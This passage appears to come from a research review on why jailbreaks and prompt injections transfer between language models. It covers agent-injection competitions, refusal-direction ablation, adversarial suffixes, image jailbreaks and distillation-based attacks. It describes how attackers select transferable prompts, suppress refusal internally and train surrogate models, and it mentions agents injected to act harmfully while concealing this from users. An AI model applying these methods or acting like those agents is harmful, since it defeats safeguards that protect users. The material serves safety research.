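The researchers in both studies did not tailor their prompts to any particular model, so these prompts have no source model of the kind that suffixes have. When one such prompt succeeds on models from nine companies, those models share a weakness. Their refusal training works for requests in a familiar form but generalizes poorly to the same requests in an unfamiliar one. The result doesn't show that developing a prompt on one model makes it more likely to succeed on another. To show that, researchers have to compare prompts built or selected on a source model with similar prompts developed without one.

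In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts that break several models are more likely to work on others. (Despite the title, they did not train one model on another's answers.) They started with 200 harmful requests and ran four existing attack programs, all of which produce readable prompts, against four small open models (two Llamas, a Gemma and an OLMo). They ranked the resulting large pool of prompts by how many of the four models each one had broken, kept the top 500, and tried these on ten other models, including larger, newer and proprietary ones. The selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a random 500 from the same pool.

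Selection on the source models therefore added 28.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that success on small open models predicts success elsewhere, and an attacker can exploit that without contacting the target. But most of the 81.8% doesn't depend on selection, since random prompts from the pool worked more than half the time.

The attack programs had produced the random prompts using the four source models, so these prompts are not an untouched baseline either. The plain requests, with no attack, succeeded 18.4% of the time. The increase from 18.4% to 53.1% combines the effect of disguising a request at all with the effect of adapting the disguise to a source model, and the experiment can't separate the two.

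Zhang and colleagues also checked whether selection favours targets related to the source models. When they rebuilt the set without the two Llama models, the success rate on the larger Llama-3.1-70B fell from 93.8% to 93.6%. Leaving out Gemma lowered the rate on Gemma-2-27B from 90.2% to 88.6%. Most of the selected prompts seem to be strong against most models, and hardly any seem to exploit a quirk of one family. By contrast, the image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues transferred only between very similar models.

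### What happened when people attacked many models

Public competitions provide the largest collections of human-written attacks on particular models. Gray Swan, a US company that tests AI systems, runs them with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and pays participants for successful attacks. The targets are agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, a web browser or a code editor. Many of the attacks are indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An injection may get the agent to harm its own user without asking for anything the model would normally refuse, so these results cover a broader range of adversarial prompts than jailbreaks.

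In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The organizers then tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were more likely to work on other models, and models from the same developer often had similar weaknesses. One readable template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of the test scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on models from Meta and Cohere.

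The most detailed figures come from a later competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low partly because they include every failed draft, so they are not comparable with the success rates of finished prompts.

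To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on the 13 models and two others. The table shows some of the results.

| Attacks that had broken | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
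| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | More than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | More than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had broken the most robust model worked on any other model about half the time or more, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus. Across all 2,679 attacks, the success rate was 53% on Qwen and 2.5% on Opus. Each model's rate includes the attacks that had already broken that model, so 2.5% slightly overstates transfer to Opus. At least 22 of the roughly 67 successes on Opus came from the 44 attacks that had already broken it. Without those 44, the rate would be at most about 1.7%.

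Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with almost no changes. The largest group of near-identical prompts contained 63 successful attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the cause is a weakness in something all the models share, such as their training to follow instructions.

"Source" is used more loosely here than in the suffix experiments. It means the model on which a participant scored a success, which may not be the model they practised on. Participants could perfect an attack on a weak model and then adapt it for Opus, and the organizers warn that this may inflate the transfer figures. The 50 most active participants also accounted for about 88% of activity. An attack on Opus may transfer well because an unusually skilled person wrote it, regardless of which model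 they were targeting.

### Why attacks on stronger models carry over better

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. This may be right, but even if it weren't, attacks would transfer more often from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. Suppose people try the same 1,000 prompts on a strong and a weak model. Ten break the strong model, 200 break the weak one, and eight break both. Then 80% of the attacks that work on the strong model also work on the weak one, but only 4% of those that work on the weak model also work on the strong one. The percentages differ because far more prompts break the weak model.

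The example still contains evidence of a common weakness, because if the two models failed independently, only about two of the ten prompts that broke the strong model would also break the weak one. The useful comparison is therefore between the overlap and what chance would produce, since a gap between the two directions is not very informative by itself.

A standard statistical model gives a more general account. The Rasch model, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, assigns each prompt $j$ a strength $s_j$ and each language model $k$ a resistance $r_k$. The probability that the prompt succeeds depends only on the difference:

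$$P(\text{prompt } j \text{ succeeds on model } k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j-r_k)}}$$

Most prompts that break a highly resistant model will be strong, so they will tend to break less resistant models too. Many of the prompts that break a weak model will be too weak to break any other. The formula has no term for the model on which someone developed the prompt.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent the same 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 providers. A Rasch model, which places all the models on a single scale, predicted a new model's jailbreak success rate on the whole set from its answers to five of the prompts, with an average error of 12.5 percentage points. Adding information about how closely the new model's answers resembled those of other models reduced the error to 10.8 points. Answers to harmless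 prompts also helped predict vulnerability, which suggests that models differ in a general tendency to comply as well as in their reactions to particular topics.

A single scale can't explain, though, why the organizers of the 2025 competition found similar weaknesses in models from the same developer. The scenarios matter too. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and if those were easy for every model, attacks from them would transfer well however they were worded. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario would help show whether the scenarios explain the transfer.

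Even when few attacks transfer, the same ones can work on different targets far more often than chance would predict. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports a test in which researchers replayed attacks tuned against other models on two unrelated open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B. Only about 7% worked, but the two models were vulnerable to many of the same ones. Tuning had made most of the attacks too specific to transfer, and the few that did transfer exploited a weakness common to both models.

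### Filters around the model, and models from 2026

The competition matrix covers models without their input and output filters, which Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off. A real service could therefore stop attacks that are counted as successes in the matrix. The verse experiments used the default settings of each company's developer interface, so any screening active there did not prevent the high attack success rates against Google's models. These experiments did not test the extra defences that a company may add to its own products.

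Filters vary widely in how much they help. *CT0* (2026), a technical report on a language model for cybersecurity, tests two filters on 95 attacks from the competition. One blocked 94 and the other 24. These attacks were relatively weak, since Gray Swan had chosen to publish them because they broke an open Qwen model but failed on every closed one. A high blocking rate is also useful only if the filter lets harmless material through.

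Simple warnings in the prompt can also reduce transfer substantially. The 7% transfer rate in *CounterSteer* came from scenarios whose prompts warned the model about injected instructions. When the researchers removed the warnings, the rate rose to 25.4%.

A filter helps most when it catches the prompts that get past the model. An Anthropic spokesperson claims that Claude's layers work this way, telling the New York Times that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others" (*Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, May 2026, carried by The Star). The competition can't be used to test this claim because the organizers removed the other layers. For agents, blocking the final answer may also come too late. In *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defences against nine attacks on two open models and found that an agent's planning, memory or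 tool use could remain unsafe even when a filter had removed the harmful reply.

The matrix above comes from Gray Swan's 2025 competition and covers only models from that year. Gray Swan has continued to hold competitions, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which Reflection published for its own model. Figures for models released in 2026 come from smaller tests. In the *CT0* experiment, Qwen3.5-4B without a filter began the action the attacker wanted in 9 of 89 cases, although every attack in the test had broken an older and much larger Qwen model.

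*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests the same injections on five models. Three small open models followed the injected instructions 84% to 90% of the time, GPT-4o did so 55.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 10.7% of the time overall. Sonnet 5 resisted nearly all attempts to override its instructions or extract data, but injections meant to make it write false information succeeded in 45% of trials, compared with every trial on GPT-4o.

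## What a transferable prompt does inside a model

An attack's success rate measures how often it produces harmful answers, but doesn't show what it changes inside the model. Researchers can study these changes in open-weight models, where they can record every number the model computes while producing an answer. Some have looked for an internal signal associated with refusal and measured how adversarial suffixes affect it. Others have asked why text attacks can work on several models when other kinds of attack usually can't.

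### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token of text as a vector of activations, usually a few thousand numbers long, which it modifies layer by layer. The vectors at the end of the prompt determine how the answer begins, so a sign that the model is about to refuse should appear there.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this sign by comparing 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones. They averaged the model's activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other. If $x^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation vector at layer $l$ for request $t$, the refusal direction is

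$$r^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}x^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}x^{(l)}(t)$$

Subject and wording vary within both sets, so they should largely average out, leaving whatever separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The calculation gives a different vector for each layer and each token position after the request. The researchers kept the vector that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests while changing the model's other behaviour least.

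This difference might only accompany refusal without helping to cause it, so Arditi and colleagues intervened on it. To remove the direction, they replaced every activation vector $x$ with

$$x'=x-\hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The subtracted term is the part of $x$ that lies along the refusal direction, and the rest of $x$ stays as it was. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, and models refused harmless requests. When the researchers asked Gemma-7B for three health benefits of yoga, it replied that the information could be dangerous.

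Both interventions worked on all 13 open chat models in the study, which came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction barely changed most scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it had not simply damaged the models. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% of the requests in one test set, but with only 22.6% when the prompt also included the developer's default instructions. Some of what makes that model refuse therefore seems to survive the removal. The default instructions made little difference for Qwen-7B, which complied with 74.8% of the requests without them and 79.2% with them.

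### How suffixes weaken the signal

Arditi and colleagues then examined how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction by adding one suffix that worked on Qwen-1.8B to 128 harmful requests. The activations at the end of the prompt normally pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and a random suffix of the same length hardly changed that. The adversarial suffix reduced this signal to about the level of harmless requests.

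They traced the drop to the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally drew mainly on the words of the request. When the suffix was present, they drew mainly on the suffix instead, so the harmful words had much less influence on whether the model refused.

This was one suffix on one small model. Ball and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) examined the same signal on a much larger scale, using Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. For each model, they ran the GCG search 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which produced 10,000 suffixes. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gives 990,000 combinations per model.

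For each combination they calculated three quantities. Let $v$ be the model's refusal direction, $a_i$ the activation vector for request $i$ alone, and $a_{ij}$ the vector for the same request followed by suffix $j$. Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request activates refusal before anyone adds a suffix:

$$c_i=\langle a_i,v\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is larger the further $a_i$ extends along $v$. Suffix push measures how much the suffix reduces this value:

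$$\Delta_{ij}=\langle a_i,v\rangle-\langle a_{ij},v\rangle$$

Orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions. If $p(a)$ is the part of $a$ that lies along $v$, it is

$$\delta_{ij}=\big\|\,(a_{ij}-p(a_{ij}))-(a_i-p(a_i))\,\big\|$$

If we draw the refusal direction as a vertical line, connectivity is the height at which a request starts, push is how far the suffix lowers it, and orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves it sideways. For a direction of length 1, a suffix that moves a request from height 8 to height 3 and 4 units sideways has a push of 5 and an orthogonal shift of 4.

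Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the chance of success from the three quantities together. The table shows the coefficients, where a positive value means that success becomes more likely as the quantity increases. The last column covers suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen.

| Quantity | Qwen-2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
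|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 68.8% | 49.5% | 59.2% | 19.4% | 35.4% |

All the coefficients are statistically significant except the one for request connectivity on Llama 3.2. Suffix push is the strongest predictor for every model except Vicuna. When the other two quantities are at their average, one standard deviation of extra push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen ($e^{3.05}$) and by about 2.9 on Llama 3.2 ($e^{1.06}$). On Vicuna, how strongly the request activated refusal before the suffix was added matters more than push. This activation varied most across requests to Vicuna, and the model answered some of them without any suffix.

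Orthogonal shift predicts success on all four models when analyzed alone, but once the regression includes push, its effect becomes small and turns negative on two of them. This is probably because suffixes with a strong push also tend to shift the activations orthogonally, so an analysis that leaves out push attributes its effect to orthogonal shift.

How similar two requests are in meaning matters little to whether a suffix made for one works on the other. Ball and colleagues measured similarity in two ways, using the model's own activations and a separate program that measures how alike two sentences are. Neither measure explained more than 4.8% of the variation in success, and on Vicuna both explained practically none. A suffix that lowers the refusal signal for one request will often lower it for an unrelated one, which helps explain how the same suffix can work on many requests.

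Most of this evidence comes from studying one model at a time, so it explains universality better than transfer. Ball and colleagues analysed transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2, and push and connectivity predicted their success much as they did for Qwen's own suffixes. So few of Qwen's suffixes succeeded on Llama 3.2 that the analysis found no significant effects in that direction. As with the competition attacks, some asymmetry would arise simply because Llama 3.2 is harder to break. The results fit the idea that transferable suffixes weaken refusal in both models, but one pair of small models is weak evidence for it.

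A strong correlation also doesn't prove that push causes success, so Ball and colleagues tried changing the quantities directly. They reworded each request in ten ways and found that versions that activated refusal more strongly were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. They also changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with more push, which raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings. Favouring orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, although this comparison rests on 29 and 53 successes. These changes are all in the direction that a causal explanation predicts, but they are small, and favouring either quantity too heavily reduced the success rate below its starting level.

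### How much a single direction leaves out

Later research suggests that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 have cone-shaped regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. The vector that Arditi and colleagues calculated is then one of many that would work. They had presented their result as proof that such a direction exists and left open what it means. It might represent "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal.

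In their regression, Ball and colleagues count all movement that isn't along their single refusal direction as orthogonal shift. If other directions also control refusal, some of that shift may weaken refusal too, which could be one reason its effect differs so much between models.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model can't do a task or the request is too vague. The safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet shifting the activations along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The single direction may therefore capture something many kinds of refusal have in common, but miss what distinguishes them.

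Models may also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and a separate one for refusal a few tokens later. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction and left the harmfulness direction in place. Arditi and colleagues saw a suffix suppress the refusal direction, and they point out that this disagrees with a 2023 study, which found that suffixes hardly change a model's representation of harmfulness. If the two directions are separate, both results could be true, because the suffix could interfere with the step from recognizing harm to refusing.

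The evidence about suffixes also comes from small models. Ball and colleagues studied models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Arditi and colleagues analysed their suffix on a model with 1.8 billion. Neither group studied readable jailbreaks such as the poems, which could work differently.

### Why changes to text transfer better than changes to activations

Researchers calculate the refusal direction separately for each model, and a direction taken from one model means little in another. Even if two models use vectors with the same number of entries, the same entry can represent different things in each. It is therefore puzzling that one string of text can suppress refusal in both.

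*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that whether an attack transfers depends on where the attacker makes the change. On this account, a change to the input can transfer, but a change made directly to a model's activations doesn't, because another model may represent the same information differently. Suppose two people have maps of the same town, drawn at different angles. "Walk to the harbour" takes both of them to the same place, but "move your finger three centimetres up the page" doesn't.

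They prove this for a simplified case. Network A turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and combines them with weights $w$ into one output:

$$f_A(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

Network B uses the same representation after a rotation $Q$, with weights rotated to match:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde{w}=Q^{\top}w$$

The two rotations cancel, so both networks compute the same function:

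$$f_B(x)=\tilde{w}\cdot\tilde{\phi}(x)=w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)=f_A(x)$$

This holds for every input, including one that an attacker has altered. Any change to the input therefore harms both networks equally.

Now suppose that the attacker adds a vector $d$ directly to the representation. The output of network A changes by $w\cdot d$, while that of network B changes by $w\cdot(Qd)$. If the attacker may only use vectors up to a certain length, the best choice against network A is one that points along $w$. The share of its effect that remains on network B is

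$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated version $Qw$.

If the rotation is random, $Qw$ is equally likely to point anywhere in a space of $H$ dimensions. $R$ then behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/H$ and a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{H}$. The exact average, ignoring the sign, is close to

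$$\mathbb{E}\,|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Many open models with seven or eight billion parameters, including several that Gupta and colleagues tested, have $H=4096$. For these,

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\cdot 4096}}\approx 0.0125$$

or about 1.2%. An attack on the activations of network A thus keeps on average about an eightieth of its effect on network B. Half the time even that remainder works against the attacker, because $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive.

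Gupta and colleagues summarize this as harm that falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but their formula gives a slower decline. Quadrupling $H$ only halves the average effect. What does fall exponentially is the chance that a large share of the effect survives:

$$\Pr\big(|R|\geq t\big)\leq 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

With $H=4096$, the chance of keeping 10% or more is below three in a billion.

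The proof is a better explanation of why attacks on activations fail to transfer than of why text attacks succeed. It assumes that the two networks respond identically to every input, so any input attack that works on one must work on the other. Real language models give different answers to the same prompt, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these models may differ by much more than a rotation. How well a text attack transfers between them depends on how similar their responses are, which the proof does not establish.

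### Tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on image classifiers. They trained ten networks of identical design on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers used in training, so that the networks performed equally well but could arrive at different representations. Changes to the pixels fooled the other networks almost as often as the attacked one. Changes to the activations worked just as well on the attacked network but much less well on the others. Changes at the first layer transferred somewhat, perhaps because the representations have not yet diverged much there. Searching on up to seven networks at once did not improve transfer.

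For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are vectors that an attacker places in front of the request after the model has converted the text into numbers. A search program adjusts the vectors freely, so they don't have to correspond to words. The researchers trained prefixes of 80 vectors on eight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and tried each prefix on other models with vectors of the same length. The prefixes that jailbroke their source model nearly always failed on the others. But the search was unstable, and some prefixes worked poorly even on their source model, which the researchers say limits their conclusions about language models.

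Soft prompts did transfer when the models had similar representations. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Many of the prefixes worked as well on the related models as on their source model. The researchers also compared the models' activations for the same text using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was above 0.9 between the related models and below 0.05 between independently developed ones.

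A second measure suggests that some independently developed models resemble rotated copies of each other. It compares how two models arrange the same texts relative to one another, so rotating all of one model's activations doesn't change the score. Some unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.99 out of 1, although others scored only about 0.4. A high score together with a cosine similarity near zero is what one would expect if two models organized text in much the same way but along different axes.

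Text attacks transferred much better than soft prompts, though unevenly. Gupta and colleagues studied 16 vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. They used a version of the GCG search to find a suffix on two models at a time, then tried it on the other 14 without a picture. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target. Suffixes tended to succeed more often when the target's language model came from the same family as that of one of the two models used in the search, while sharing an image component made little difference. Some suffixes produced harmful answers that hardly resembled the wording the search had aimed for, so their effect went beyond making the model agree to help.

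All 16 models come from Prismatic, a research collection built by similar methods from a few open language models. Attacks therefore probably transfer more easily between them than between the products of competing companies. The wide range still shows that a text attack can transfer but doesn't always, as with the suffixes that worked on GPT-3.5 in 2023 but failed on Claude 2.

### Why image jailbreaks stay with one model

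The models in this comparison come from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues mainly used when they failed to find transferable image jailbreaks. Text attacks can therefore transfer between models on which image attacks don't, and the explanation for this difference has to involve how these models process images.

A vision-language model of this kind has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them along with the text. A later version of the study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, emphasizes that text enters through a fixed list of tokens, whereas each model has its own projector. The same picture may therefore reach two language models as very different vectors, and an adversarial picture works less like a sentence and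 more like a soft prompt.

Gupta and colleagues compared different models' vectors for 100 pictures. Just after the projector, no two models had similar vectors. By the final layer, models built on the same language model represented the pictures in nearly the same way again. They then skipped the encoder and projector and searched for harmful changes to the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks did transfer to other models, which suggests that the projector is the obstacle to transfer.

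This experiment supports the explanation better than the proof does. Pixels are an input, so if two vision-language models responded identically to every picture, the proof would imply that image attacks transfer perfectly too. The comparison with activations only works because the models do not respond identically to the tiny changes an attacker makes. The rotation argument doesn't explain why their projectors differ so much, which is a question about training.

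Schaeffer and colleagues had already found a hint that the projector was responsible. Only one target resisted even attacks developed on eight very similar models. It had gone through an extra first stage of training, which adjusted the projector and kept the language model fixed. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, this meant that its main training started with a different projector.

They also suggested another explanation: pictures give the search too much freedom. By their rough count, there are at most $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, compared with about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ pictures of the size they used. With so many options, a search can easily find one that exploits quirks of the models under attack. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models at once took no more steps than jailbreaking one.

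Too much freedom in the search can't be the whole explanation, though. A soft prompt of 80 vectors, each with thousands of numbers, also gives the search a lot of freedom, yet soft prompts transferred between the related Llama models, and so did the altered vectors after the projector. More freedom probably makes it easier to find an attack that works on only one model, but whether an attack also works on another model probably depends on how similar their representations are.

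Some vision-language models have no separate projector and process pictures and text together from the first layer. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports that image jailbreaks failed to transfer between models of this type as well. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also represent pictures too differently from one another for the jailbreaks to transfer, but did not test this. They also cite research arguing that models' representations become more alike as the models grow. If so, image jailbreaks might begin to transfer between larger models, and the failures observed so far, all in fairly small open models, would be weak evidence about the largest ones.

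## Shared data, distillation and safety training as causes

An adversarial prompt transfers when two models respond to it in similar ways. Several common development practices could give models from different developers the same weaknesses. Developers pretrain on overlapping collections of web text and use much the same network design. Some also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation, and many use similar methods to teach their models to refuse. The evidence is best for distillation, because researchers have deliberately trained one model on another's answers and measured how transfer changed. For pretraining text and network design, they have mostly compared finished models that differ in many ways at once.

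### Similar models are vulnerable to the same prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether transfer depends on how strong a prompt is on the source model and how similar the source and target are. They studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model can be the source for the other 19, which makes 380 ordered pairs. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests to produce a fixed set of 10,329 prompts.

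The researchers collected ten answers to every prompt from every model, more than two million in all. GPT-4o-mini, following the instructions of a public test called StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). If $J(p,r_j)$ is the score of answer $r_j$ to the original request $p$, the strength of the jailbreak prompt $\tilde{p}$ on source model $A$ is the average score:

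$$\mu(\tilde{p},A)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}J(p,r_j)$$

Success on target model $B$ is the highest of the ten scores:

$$\delta(\tilde{p},B)=\max_{j}J(p,r_j)$$

For nearly one prompt in five, the scores of the ten answers ranged from 0 to 1, so a study that took only one answer per prompt could have recorded either a complete failure or a complete success. Using the highest score assumes a persistent attacker, as did the 2023 tests on PaLM-2, which counted a success in any of eight answers.

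To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave all the models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through the network. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest. If $G_A$ is the set of all such links between a prompt and its neighbours in model $A$, the similarity of two models is the number of links they have in common divided by the number that appear in either:

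$$m(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

The score is 1 if both models give every prompt the same neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, which gives a score of about 0.005. The researchers used harmless prompts so that the score would not depend on how the models refuse.

They then checked how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted whether it would succeed on the target, with success defined as a score of at least 0.5. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source is useless as a predictor, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly.

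No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity therefore seems sufficient, but not necessary, for a prompt's strength on one model to predict its success on the other. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens as models grow. But only six of their models are that large, and three of those are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so the tighter relation may be due as much to how closely related the models are as to their size.

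A high AUROC also does not imply a high transfer rate. Only a handful of prompts might succeed against a well-protected target, but the AUROC would still be high if those were among the strongest on the source. Because the prompts came from a fixed collection, few were adapted to the source, and the experiment mostly tests weaknesses that models share. As in the Rasch model, some prompts should work on many models simply because they are strong, and this would explain the high AUROC of some pairs of dissimilar models.

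Differences in ability could also explain part of the result. Several of the 33 jailbreak types encode the request, and a small model may fail to decode it. Two models of similar ability would then succeed and fail on the same encoded prompts for reasons unrelated to safety training. Finally, Angell and colleagues measured similarity at four-fifths of the network's depth because that depth predicted transfer best, so the relation between similarity and transfer may be somewhat weaker in models they did not study.

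### How this fits with transfer between differently arranged models

Gupta and colleagues argue that text attacks, unlike attacks on activations, can transfer between models whose representations do not line up. These results seem to conflict with that argument only because the two groups measure similarity differently.

Rotating a model's activations lowers the cosine similarity that Gupta and colleagues use, but it doesn't change the overlap score that Angell and colleagues use, because each prompt keeps the same neighbours. A text attack transfers if both models respond to the text in the same way, and models that group inputs in the same way probably often do.

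Neighbour overlap may therefore predict transfer because it accompanies similar behaviour. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that networks can behave alike even when their representations are not aligned. This may be another reason some pairs with little overlap were vulnerable to the same prompts.

A model's behaviour also predicts its vulnerability better than its provider does. Helm and colleagues predicted each model's vulnerability by comparing its answers to five prompts with other models' answers, and these predictions were more accurate than using the average rate for the provider's other models. The comparison slightly disadvantages the provider average, because many providers had no other model in the sample and the researchers had to use the average of all models instead.

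Helm and colleagues found the same pattern for defences. They looked for the prompt additions that best protected one model and tried them on others. Borrowing a defence from a model that gave similar answers worked 4.1% better than borrowing one from a model by the same provider. Defences tuned on just three well-chosen models were enough to cover the whole group. If one defence helps several companies' models, those models probably share some weaknesses, and the cause must be something that isn't specific to one company.

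### Training one model on another's answers

Similar models usually share several ingredients, so a correlation cannot show which of them matters. Angell and colleagues therefore made models from different families more similar and measured transfer again. In each of three pairs, they trained one model, the student, on the other model's answers to harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own earlier refusals of harmful requests, because fine-tuning can otherwise weaken a model's safeguards. The training data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

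Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when Gemma-2-27B was the teacher and Qwen-2.5-14B was the student. This means the share of neighbours the two models had in common rose from about 44% to about 59%. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs, which matched a 7-billion-parameter Qwen with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and with a smaller Llama. Most of the rise came early in training. These are large changes, since few of the original pairs scored above 0.5.

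Transfer from student to teacher rose in all three pairs. Prompts from the fixed set that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher as training progressed. Suffixes built on the trained student also worked better on the teacher than suffixes built on the student before training. The attack closely resembles Papernot and colleagues' 2016 attack on image classifiers, in which they trained a local model to imitate a remote one. Here, though, the imitation involved only harmless questions, which a company watching for harmful ones would have no reason to block.

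The distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues is the best evidence that any particular factor causes transfer, because it changed that factor deliberately. It supports the claim that training a student model on a teacher's outputs makes attacks on the student transfer to the teacher. Angell and colleagues also conclude that greater similarity between the models improved transfer, which is harder to establish because the two did not rise in step during training. They suggest that this mismatch arose because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. The student could also have acquired something else from the teacher that improved transfer, such as its way of opening a helpful answer.

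The way they calculated transfer allows another explanation. They averaged success on the teacher over prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold, and which prompts pass can change as the student changes. If training on refusals made the student harder to jailbreak, only the strongest prompts would still pass, and strong prompts succeed more often on any model, whether or not the student has come to resemble it. Repeating the training with a different teacher would test this. If transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, imitation of that teacher could not be the reason.

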